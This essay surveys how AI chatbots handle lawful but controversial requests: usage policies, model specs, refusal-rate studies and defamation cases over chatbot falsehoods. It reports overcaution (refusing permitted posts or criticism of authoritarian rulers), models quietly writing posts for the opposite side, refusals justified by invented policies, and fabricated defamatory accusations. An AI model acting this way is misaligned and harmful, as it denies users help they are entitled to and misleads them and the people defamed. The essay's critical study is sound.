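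The audit's scores for terms and policies are a limited guide to how models answer, because usage policies state what users may do, while training determines much of what a model will do. xAI scored 11 points out of 16, Anthropic 7, and no other company more than 4. xAI did so well partly because it had fewer rules to criticise, but a company could delete its misinformation rule without changing any of its model's answers. Models can also refuse requests without a written rule. The Oversight Board found some that justified refusals by citing general policies that, as far as it could tell, did not exist.

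### Does a test for states fit a company?

The auditors chose human rights law because it offers a reasonably consistent standard for products used around the world. US constitutional law protects speech more strongly, but it protects expression that many other democracies prohibit. Irene Khan, who followed Kaye as the UN's expert on free expression, also argues that companies that base their rules on international standards can better resist states that want lawful speech removed.

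Still, the test is meant for states, which can fine and imprison people, and that is why its requirements for any restriction are so strict. A company that declines to write a cruel joke does nothing comparable, and it would be odd to require it to prove that declining was the least intrusive way to protect public morals. The auditors admit it is unclear how far these standards apply to chatbots, whose conversations are private and go back and forth. They are also not concerned with specialised products, since a bank's customer service bot may sensibly decline to discuss elections.

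Article 19's list of legitimate aims also fits companies badly. It includes protecting the reputations of others but not the restricting party's own, because a minister must not ban a pamphlet to spare himself embarrassment. Companies openly try to protect their own reputations. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A strict reading of Article 19 would rule out that aim and leave no room for the staff's own moral objections. Neither result is reasonable for a private company, though ruling out self-protection becomes more attractive as the company answers a larger share of the public's questions.

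The demand for clear, public rules and stated reasons fits companies much better. Developers can meet it with little effort and remain just as free to decline, and it lets users and rivals see what is missing. Requiring reasons also separates deliberate restrictions from accidents of training, because nobody at the company will be able to state an aim for the accidents.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

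Some developers now publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, which are better evidence of their aims than their usage policies. OpenAI reorganised its description, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) relies less on rules and more on explaining to the model what Anthropic wants and why.

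OpenAI wants its models to approach questions objectively by default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because she seems to want it. The user who requests the case for voter tests has asked explicitly, so she should get it. Anthropic's guidance leads to the same result for different reasons. It asks Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, and to weigh many values, including access to information and political freedom.

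Both companies see a downside to refusing. *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* (McKay) quotes OpenAI's view, in the February 2025 Model Spec, that refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules in the current version are defaults that users and the businesses building on the model can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Anthropic warns Claude that unhelpful answers are not automatically safe, and suggests picturing everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. That method favours answering the question about voter tests, since hardly anyone could do harm with the reply.

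If Claude does decline, it should tell the user, who can then look for help elsewhere, and it should not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best. It does not have to give its reasons. This protects users from hidden omissions, which competition does a poor job of correcting. The Oversight Board's proposal would give users more, because companies would have to identify the restriction behind a refusal.

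The documents differ most over whose judgement should count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but she decides whether to send it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same caution to the company. If OpenAI trained its models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

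Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's choices, including those it would not make, and to favour their autonomy when a lawful activity endangers only them. But Anthropic gives Claude more room to act on its own ethical judgement, and Claude may decline a task it finds sufficiently wrong. This complicates the case for the default. The freedom to decline exists to protect people's convictions, but a refusal based on the model's judgement in a single conversation may not reflect the convictions of anyone at Anthropic, so it would have to be justified by the model's ability to judge harm well.

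OpenAI's approach has an advantage by the standard of legality, because users can predict the result of a rule more easily than the result of a judgement. The advantage shrinks in difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance where values conflict, which is where users would most want to know what to expect. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, so a user who gets a refusal can't tell from the Model Spec alone whether OpenAI intended it.

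## How freely do AI systems answer lawful but controversial requests?

Developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Researchers test what the models actually do by sending them lawful but contentious requests and counting how many they fulfil. By 2025, most leading models would explain the arguments for nearly any position. They were less reliable at writing material for users to publish, and in 2026 several refused requests to criticise authoritarian rulers far more often than requests to criticise democratic ones.

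### Arguments and Facebook posts

In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent the same 64 requests to eight models. In 24 of these, the user mentioned that some people hold a certain view and asked for their arguments. The other 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting a view. The requests took opposing sides on questions such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments, whether Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election threatened democracy, and whether Russia or Ukraine was responsible for the war. The researchers accepted a reply that added counterarguments, but a reply that contradicted the request counted as a refusal. The models fulfilled these shares of the requests:

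| Model | Arguments (24) | Facebook posts (40) | All (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% |

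The American and French models set out the arguments every time, so a user who wanted to understand the case for voter tests would probably have got it from any of them. But Claude Sonnet 4 might well have declined to write a post making that case for her to publish under her own name. With these six models, refusals limited users' help with expression more than their access to information.

Models had refused more often the year before. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) tested five chatbots with 28 similar requests, and the chatbots refused just over 40% on average. The three companies in both tests all fulfilled a larger share of requests the second time: Anthropic went from 36% to 73%, Google from 46% to 91%, and OpenAI from 71% to 80%. The researchers changed some of the requests between tests, but nearly the same share asked for Facebook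 posts, so the increase wasn't caused by asking for fewer of those posts.

Some of the 2024 refusals were one-sided. Four of the five chatbots wrote a post defending transgender women's participation in women's tournaments but refused to write one opposing it. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 69% of Americans said that transgender athletes should compete only on teams that match their birth gender. The fifth chatbot, Claude 2, treated both sides alike by refusing all 18 requested posts.

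In the 2024 test, an answer could count as fulfilling a request even if it mostly argued against the view it was asked to explain. When the researchers asked the chatbot Pi why some people oppose transgender women's participation, it gave 55 words to their reasons and 92 to why they were wrong, and this counted as a success. The researchers also ran their 28 requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only one as against OpenAI's policies, although ChatGPT had refused eight. Many of ChatGPT's refusals may therefore have come from training that was more cautious than the company's written rules.

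Companies may have a reason to treat posts differently from explanations. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama suggest that developers might want to make contentious material slightly harder to produce, or to limit polarisation on social media. They object that such refusals restrict users' autonomy and can exclude people with fairly common opinions. That seems right when an adult wants a single post on a publicly debated subject. Polarisation is a more serious worry when someone wants a thousand posts for a thousand fake accounts, but none of these requests was for that.

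### Posts that argue the wrong side

A model can also withhold an argument without refusing. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University looked for this in a companion chapter to the report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025). They sampled 50 headlines from 30 news sources popular in the US and used AI to turn them into 264 questions of opinion. They asked four models to answer each question both "yes" and "no", and to write a social media post for each side. GPT-4o, one of the four, classified which side each text took.

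None of the models refused any request, and their direct answers took the requested side more than 90% of the time. But when asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 wrote one arguing "yes" in 22% of cases, Grok 4 in 6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 3%. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to argue that suspending a professor over online comments about Gaza would not infringe academic freedom, but its post defended academic freedom. DeepSeek was asked to argue that China was destabilising the Middle East by supplying Iran with materials for missile fuel, but it wrote that China strictly follows international law.

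Some of these reversals may be mistakes. The instructions were awkward, because the model had to use the arguments for a "no" answer without repeating or directly answering the question. "No" was also a strange answer to some questions, such as whether it is important for event organisers to put safety first. Human coders found that only 89% of GPT-4o's judgements were correct. But Grok and Gemini handled the same instructions, so confusion probably doesn't explain all the reversals.

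The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, which summarises both tests, describes outright refusal as now rare. That description fits Greene and Shapiro's findings better than those of the organisation's own test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 left more than a quarter of the requests unfulfilled.

### Criticising presidents and kings

The Oversight Board tested a narrower kind of speech, criticism of people in power. In March 2026 it sent seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two requests asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job. The last two asked for an argument that violence against the authority was justified and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. The Board made each request five times about each of four targets (a named leader,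 an office, an institution and the government as a whole) in each of ten places. After some technical failures, it had 13,524 replies.

The models refused 34% of requests to criticise the authorities in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively enforce laws against such criticism. They refused 14% of such requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, which either lack such laws or hardly ever use them. The Board sent every request from an Australian internet address, so the user was in none of these places.

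The Oversight Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate against the Chinese or Saudi government and can't get help with a flyer. The Board's test didn't quite cover this case, because its published flyer prompts began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. The wording "There is a protest in Thailand" gave good reason to think that someone might hand out the flyer in Thailand, where it could lead to prison. This may partly explain why the models generally refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks, which mentioned no protest.

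The danger still doesn't justify a refusal. A Thai dissident probably understands the risk better than the model does. The model can warn her and write the flyer anyway, which would interfere with her speech much less than refusing.

### A few models account for the gap

The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.2 refused 23% of requests for criticism in permissive places and 24% in restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Refusal rates rose from 0% in permissive places to 30% in restrictive ones for Llama 4 Maverick, from 1% to 30% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 16% to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The Board calls this last model Claude Sonnet 4, but it is newer than the Claude Sonnet 4 in the table above.) DeepSeek's two models had gaps of 26 and 28 points, slightly smaller than those of Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro, so the pattern isn't limited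 to companies that answer to a repressive government.

Refusals also depended on which ruler the flyer opposed. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers against President Erdoğan of Turkey and none against the king of Cambodia. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five against Donald Trump, all five against King Charles, three of five against the Japanese prime minister, and none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king.

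Taiwan fits poorly with the idea that models reflect local law. It protects political criticism well, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, higher than at least one country that punishes critics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for criticism of Taiwanese authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. (The Board's table on Taiwan seems to mix up the labels of the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, but the Claude figures match its text.) Perhaps these models treat any politics connected with China as sensitive. If so, they may be responding to how sensitive a place appears in their training data, regardless of what its laws permit.

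With only ten places to compare, the Board can't separate the effect of censorship laws from that of everything else the restrictive places have in common. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Nicolas Suzor nevertheless sees a "clear implication" that the models somehow reflect repressive countries' restrictions on speech. The cause makes no difference to a user who can't get her flyer, but it matters to the developer, because dropping an over-cautious rule is much easier than finding and correcting an association that the model picked up from millions of web pages.

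The gap between permissive and restrictive places disappeared for the other requests. The models refused 41% of requests for an opinion in both groups. When requests involved violence, they refused 94% for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones, although Grok 4 Fast was an exception, refusing 61% and 89%. So the models were not generally reluctant to discuss repressive governments. The companies' choices probably matter more for opinions. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost always gave an opinion. Gemini 3 Flash often declined, although it wrote every flyer and limerick criticising the same authorities.

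When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places than in permissive ones. Among replies that advised against protesting, the models mentioned risk in the reasoning they wrote before answering in 57% of those about restrictive places and 12% of those about permissive places. Both DeepSeek models advised against protesting every time the target was Chinese.

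### Can a model explain its own refusal?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Erdoğan and told the user that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country", but it did write flyers against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers against Xi, once on the grounds that it did not produce material criticising world leaders. It wrote all five against Trump and all five against the president of Taiwan.

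A language model writes its explanation for refusing the same way it writes the rest of the reply, and it has no record of which training examples made it likely to refuse. A general policy is a plausible reason for refusing, so a model may well cite one whether or not it exists. It would therefore be a mistake to treat these replies as lies or as leaks of a secret policy.

The same caution applies to explanations that sound like admissions. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the Thai king, citing lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. Its reasoning mentioned such laws in almost every reply about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. This explanation is a useful clue because it matches the model's behaviour, and it would be worth very little otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro readily criticised Erdoğan, who is not a monarch, and King Charles, whose country does not enforce such laws.

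Researchers learn more by changing one detail of a request, such as the ruler's name, and comparing the replies. This can identify what triggers a refusal, but researchers would need to see the company's training data and instructions to learn whether anyone there intended it. The Board suggests that weak, irregular patterns may come from the training data and that consistent ones more likely come from post-training. That is a reasonable guess, but the Board's data can't confirm it.

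### When models approve of restrictions

A model that answers every question may still endorse censorship. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models whether government actions that limit a right, such as detaining people without charge, were acceptable. The study used 144 scenarios in eight languages and scored the replies from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement).

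All eleven models endorsed limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights, which include freedom of expression. Most endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, differed most between languages, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The models also endorsed restrictions more readily in a natural disaster than during civil unrest. Some approval is reasonable because human rights treaties allow certain restrictions in an emergency.

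Instructions could greatly change a model's answers. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, averaged 2.27 without special instructions, one of the lowest scores. When the researchers told it to be a staunch defender of government authority, its score approached 5. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 2.4 in English under the same instruction, but its score shifted more in Romanian and Chinese. An operator can therefore make some models advocate restriction by adding one sentence to the system prompt.

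These scores are rough. GPT-4.1 both wrote the scenarios and graded the replies. The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, but it refused more than half of the time. Four graduate students who rated 20 of the scenarios agreed exactly only 21% of the time. The form of the answer also mattered. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the students when it had to reply with a number, but seven were significantly more favourable to restrictions when they wrote a paragraph.

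Differences between languages also mean that English results may not hold for everyone. Fortune (2026) describes a separate study in which scholars at American universities questioned chatbots in several languages. They found that foreign governments' controls can affect US-built models if the training data include non-English text that those governments have influenced. An American company could therefore pass on censorship without choosing to or noticing.

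### Why the figures don't add up to one ranking

These studies define refusal in different ways. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accepted a reply that gave both sides, as long as it did what the user asked. The Oversight Board counted a balanced answer as a refusal if the user had asked for a yes or no. A company that trains its model to stay neutral on political opinions will therefore look restrictive in the Board's figures, whether or not neutrality is a fault. Greene and Shapiro counted only explicit refusals and recorded reversed posts separately. Under Calvet-Bademunt's definition, they would have counted GPT-4o as refusing about a fifth of the requests for posts arguing "no", instead of none.

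Results also depend on which model judges the replies. SpeechMap, an open research project, has collected about 569,000 replies from 269 models to requests for contentious writing. It first used GPT-4o to judge them and later switched to a cheaper model from xAI. The average across all models barely changed, but the share of requests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was judged to have fulfilled fell from 35% to 29%, though its replies were the same. On a sample chosen to compare possible judges, most agreed with GPT-4o slightly less than 80% of the time.

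Another weakness is that both studies used few requests. Calvet-Bademunt's team chose its 64 by consensus and sent each one once, so a single reply moves a model's total by about 1.6 points. One attempt isn't enough because replies vary. When the Board repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the flyer against Japan's prime minister, the model wrote it three times and refused twice. The Board collected more replies, but from only seven basic requests, all in English.

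These researchers mainly tested the models through direct connections, without the system prompts and filters that companies may add to the chatbots most people use. The Board switched off the hosting companies' extra filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have reduced refusals. In a small check, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tried 12 requests per model by hand in the chat interfaces and found similar refusal rates.

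The organisations also have their own aims and funders. The Future of Free Speech, based at Vanderbilt University, works to promote free expression, and the Rising Tide Foundation and the Swedish Postcode Lottery Foundation supported its report. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to adopt human rights standards. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, and one of the ten models was Meta's. The Board states that Meta had no role in the research, and it commissioned an outside review from Duco Advisors. The results did not favour Meta, whose model had one of the wider gaps. These interests are more likely to have influenced the choice of requests than the counting.

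A higher acceptance rate is mostly better for lawful political argument but not for every request, although a group that promotes free speech will naturally treat it as better. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, while recent GPT and Claude models almost never did. In the Board's test, the same Gemini model refused 30% of requests to criticise authorities in repressive countries, a combination that is hard to justify under any theory of free speech.

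### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies. The most recent results come from an undated SpeechMap update that covers models from early 2026. Grok 4.20 fulfilled 98.2% of requests when it reasoned before answering, but only 62.6% when it didn't. Mistral AI overtook xAI as the company with the highest average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fulfilled 29% without reasoning and 36% with it. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues recorded 73% for Claude Sonnet 4, but they used different requests, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's models became more restrictive.

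As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable test of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their guidance for models since the 2025 test, so its results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 may not accurately reflect what the companies' current models refuse.

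## Should an AI system be held to a duty of truthfulness?

A model that fulfils every lawful request can still fill its replies with falsehoods. Suppose a user asks about the history of voter tests, and the system tells her that Southern states applied literacy tests fairly to everyone. A neighbour who told her this would be badly wrong, but no official in a liberal society would punish him. The law penalises falsehood only in particular settings, such as perjury, fraud, false advertising and defamation. It leaves the rest to argument and to people's reluctance to be known as liars.

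It makes sense for the state not to punish people for ordinary errors. Mill thought that even false opinions were useful to those who reject them, and fear of punishment would keep people from saying true things they couldn't prove. It is less clear that a program should get the same latitude when millions of people use it and it has no social standing to lose.

### True statements or sincere ones

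Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, argue for holding AI to a higher standard than people. They separate two properties that are easy to confuse:

- An *honest* system states something only if it believes it.
- A *truthful* system states something only if it is true.

We mostly expect honesty from people, so we don't call a witness a liar for sincerely misremembering the colour of a car. Evans and colleagues prefer a standard of truthfulness for AI, mainly because an evaluator can check a statement against the world without settling what, if anything, a model believes. For the same reason, the standard can apply even if machines cannot strictly assert anything. An honesty rule would also be easy to evade, because a developer could build a system so opaque that nobody could identify its beliefs. And if training rewards a system both for calling a product safe and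 for believing what it says, the system may come to believe that the product is safe.

No system can be right about everything, so they propose that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. In one of their examples, a system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind, UVB. Evaluators could put other sales systems in the same position. If almost all of them would give a more accurate answer or admit they didn't know, the claim was negligent. The system's own ability doesn't matter, because otherwise a company could excuse its falsehoods by using a weak model. The standard would rise as AI improves.

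The comparison fails if every seller's system has the same reason to exaggerate. Evaluators could instead give each claim an accuracy score from 0 to 1, have benchmark AI systems score it too, and call the claim negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. To judge a whole system, they could measure how false each claim is as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger *a* gives more weight to serious falsehoods. One claim that scores 0 counts as much as ten claims that score 0.9 if *a* is 1, and as much as a thousand of them if *a* is 3. Evans and colleagues want the standard to focus on claims that any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth.

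A system could meet this standard and still mislead people by leaving things out. Evans and colleagues accept that for the sake of a clear rule, and hope that users will catch omissions by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. Such questions help only a user who is already suspicious, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments were poor at noticing errors.

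### Why a stricter rule might cost less

The usual restraints on lying work poorly on AI. A company that wants to deceive its customers normally needs employees to do it, and some of them will refuse or talk to a journalist, which a program won't do. Shame doesn't restrain a model either, and many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, which is hard to attribute to a model.

Evans and colleagues also expect high standards to be easier to enforce on AI than on people. A developer might eventually build a system that nobody can induce to lie. Companies can record what a system writes and check it later, whereas recording everything a person says would be intolerable surveillance. People sometimes need to lie to protect their privacy, but an AI assistant can decline to comment, as long as it does so consistently enough that the refusal reveals nothing.

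Finally, they argue that a rule for AI would restrict freedom very little, because people could still say whatever they liked. This argument is weaker if AI answers deserve protection for their readers' sake. Readers lose almost nothing when a rule keeps a chatbot from inventing a court case, but they lose a good deal if evaluators mistakenly class a minority opinion as false and the chatbot can no longer explain it sympathetically. The stricter standard is therefore much easier to defend for fabrications than for errors in general.

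Evans and colleagues doubt that customer demand would be enough to make AI systems truthful without a rule, because customers can't detect many of the falsehoods they are told, and some of the benefit of a truthful system goes to people who never pay for it.

### Careless speech and a legal duty

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry less about flagrant falsehoods than about small ones that only an expert would notice. They call the problem "careless speech". An answer to a factual question counts if a reasonable user would take it as authoritative and it contains errors, draws on only one school of thought, omits vital context, gives no sign of uncertainty, or lacks or misreports sources.

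In December 2023, Wachter and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted, though he had not been. Bing invented a scandal and linked to a *Financial Times* article about the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump, whose stories it had mixed up. One such answer does little damage, but the researchers fear that errors will accumulate as people repeat them and developers train later models on them.

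Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) find that European law contains few duties to tell the truth, most of which bind particular professions or state bodies. The most promising precedent they identify is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice found Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. They propose a new legal duty for companies that provide general-purpose models to reduce careless speech, align the models with reliable sources and make those sources more varied and representative. The University of Oxford (2024) lists fact checking and confidence scores among the remedies, and quotes Wachter as hoping to move towards "public governance of truth in LLMs".

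The two proposals differ most over what a rule can safely include. Evans and colleagues leave out completeness and balance because they think those ideas are too vague to enforce fairly. Wachter and colleagues include both in their definition, while conceding that observers can reasonably disagree about whether a given answer is careless. That concession matters little when a developer uses the definition to improve its product. A regulator using it to impose fines, however, must decide which schools of thought deserved a place in an answer before calling it unrepresentative.

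### What the conversation is for

The right standard also depends on what people are trying to do. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argue that the norms of good conversation vary between domains such as science, democratic debate and creative writing. In science, claims should be supported by evidence. Democratic debate also needs accuracy, but people with conflicting values have to be able to deal with one another, so civility and toleration matter more. In creative writing, a storyteller can ignore the facts altogether.

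Evans and colleagues deal with fiction through caveats. If a system announces a story, the false sentences that follow are not false claims, though the announcement doesn't excuse a falsehood the system tells a week later. The essay defending voter tests falls somewhere between a story and a report. It may be one-sided, as the user asked, but an invented study would mislead her about what evidence exists and, if she posts the essay, would mislead readers who never saw her request. A duty of truthfulness should therefore cover the factual claims in a persuasive essay but not its slant.

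### Who would decide what is true?

Under Evans and colleagues' proposal, certifiers could test systems before release and adjudicators could rule on disputed statements afterwards. But these people may be wrong, or may serve someone with an interest in the answer. Evans and colleagues themselves compare the worst outcome to the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A governing party could appoint sympathetic adjudicators, whose rulings would remain in use after the party left office, as precedents or as training data for automated evaluators. The US government is already asking for "truth-seeking" AI, so officials might plausibly take an interest in such a body. Even honest evaluators would make mistakes. For example, a panel of geologists in 1940 would probably have marked a system down for saying that continents move.

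How well the proposed safeguards work depends on the kind of question. Some questions are settled. Southern officials did not apply literacy tests equally to Black and white citizens, and a system that flatly says they did has stated a negligent falsehood. But Evans and colleagues would let a system express nearly any dissenting view if it is suitably tentative. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. That rule would have protected the claim about continents. Because a skilful system might still persuade a user despite the caveat, they suggest that the standard could require it to state the consensus whenever it departs from one. This is a light burden, and it leaves the dissenting argument available.

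Whether minimum wage laws increase unemployment is a contested empirical question. Informed people disagree without making obvious mistakes, so a confident "yes" and a confident "no" both overstate the evidence. A system can report what surveys of economists have found, summarise the main arguments and state how uncertain its own reading is. An evaluator can check that the surveys exist and that the system reports them accurately without having an opinion on the minimum wage.

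Citing sources and stating uncertainty work well here, but the evaluator keeps its power because somebody still has to decide which questions are open. A captured evaluator could reclassify the truth about literacy tests as disputed, without declaring it false, and every system would then have to hedge about it. A cautious developer might hedge about everything anyway, until users ignored the caveats.

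Suppose the user asks whether it is unjust to make citizens pass a test before they vote. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true at all, and those who believe they can be true have no agreed way to check them. Evaluators can still check the factual premises, such as who would fail the test, and claims about opinion, such as how many philosophers support the idea. They should not judge the moral conclusion true or false, even when nearly everyone shares it. A standard of truthfulness also can't settle whether the system should treat both sides equally, which is a question of even-handedness.

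Having several evaluators would make it harder for one faction to control the result. Evans and colleagues favour this at least while the institutions are new, and also suggest decentralised models such as Wikipedia and prediction markets. But having more evaluators also means there are more bodies a faction could capture, and a developer could choose the most lenient one. Competition between evaluators works best for voluntary certificates, since a user can see that two certifiers disagree and decide for herself. A court deciding whether to punish a company, however, has to resolve the disagreement. Evaluators also need to understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging, which was easier to arrange in 2021 than it is now.

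All this favours keeping legal penalties for specific, checkable falsehoods that injure someone. The law of defamation already covers many of those.

### Defamation without a state of mind

A person can generally sue for defamation over a false statement that harms her reputation and reaches someone else. American law also requires fault. Private individuals usually have to show at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The fault requirement aims to keep fear of lawsuits from silencing people who report in good faith.

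The malice requirement assumes that someone considered the statement before it was published. A claimant suing a newspaper looks for malice in the reporter or editor responsible, but nobody at an AI company has read the sentence a model generates for one user. If courts require an employee who knew the specific claim was false, they will almost never find one. If courts require only that the company knew its model sometimes generates false statements, the company will be at fault for every false accusation, however hard it tried to prevent them.

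This difficulty was central to *Walters v. OpenAI*. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) says this was apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial.

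The judge gave three independent reasons for her ruling (Tedone, 2026). First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because he knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings. Second, Walters had not shown negligence, let alone actual malice. Third, he had no damages to recover. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and Walters admitted under questioning that it had done him no actual harm. Walters had argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent, since OpenAI knew it would invent things. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault, and that any company operating a large language model would then be liable for every mistake.

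The ruling appears to have ended the case, but the facts were so favourable to OpenAI that it is a weak guide to harder cases. It relied partly on disclaimers, and Walters's lawyers fairly reply in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) that OpenAI is like a neighbourhood gossip who begins by saying that she doesn't know whether the story is true. Tedone adds that disclaimers may count for less as people come to trust AI more. The ruling also measured OpenAI's care against industry practice, but Eric Goldman's blog points out that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets that practice itself.

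A law clinic at New York University had urged the judge to apply a different test, which asks whether OpenAI could have used an alternative design that would have prevented the falsehood, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025). This test resembles Evans and colleagues' comparison with other systems. It fits AI better than a search for guilty knowledge, because engineers can test whether another design would have avoided the error. But it would be expensive to litigate, with experts on both sides.

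English law generally doesn't require a defamation claimant to prove fault, but it does require serious harm to reputation. Tedone thinks a claimant like Walters would struggle to show such harm when the only reader didn't believe the accusation.

### Starbuck, Keene and the effect of a warning

A company's position changes once someone tells it about a particular falsehood. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck says he complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024 about its chatbot's false statements, and that its legal department received written notices in July and August 2025. He is suing over 22 later outputs, including claims that he was a rapist, a convicted criminal and a participant in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that any of them are true.

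On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). She distinguished *Walters* because that ruling came after the parties had gathered evidence. She had no reliable record of which disclaimers Google's users saw, so she declined to give the disclaimers any weight yet. Delaware's rules also required her to accept Starbuck's allegations and ask only whether he could possibly succeed, a test the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes as unusually permissive.

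Some of those allegations come from the chatbot's own output. Starbuck says this included admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and of having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Before seeing any evidence, Adams would not rule out that the system could examine its own programming. The chatbot's admissions are very weak evidence, because a model's confession is no more reliable than its explanation of a refusal, and Starbuck himself alleges that this chatbot makes things up.

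The written notices are a much better basis for his claim. If someone at Google read them, had the power to act and let the same accusations continue, that person had the knowledge that was missing in *Walters*. But the judge had not seen what the notices said, and she left open whether a company's lawyers count as the people responsible for its model's output. The parties can now gather evidence on both points. The ruling also doesn't decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted that it can for the purposes of this motion only.

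A federal case in Illinois raises the same issue about search summaries. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews repeatedly told users he was serving a life sentence. A judge let part of his suit proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he filed a new complaint in October alleging that the false statements had continued into late September, long after he told Google about them. PPC Land, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot as of October 2025. Neither Starbuck nor Keene appears to have been awarded any.

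### More accurate, or only more reluctant?

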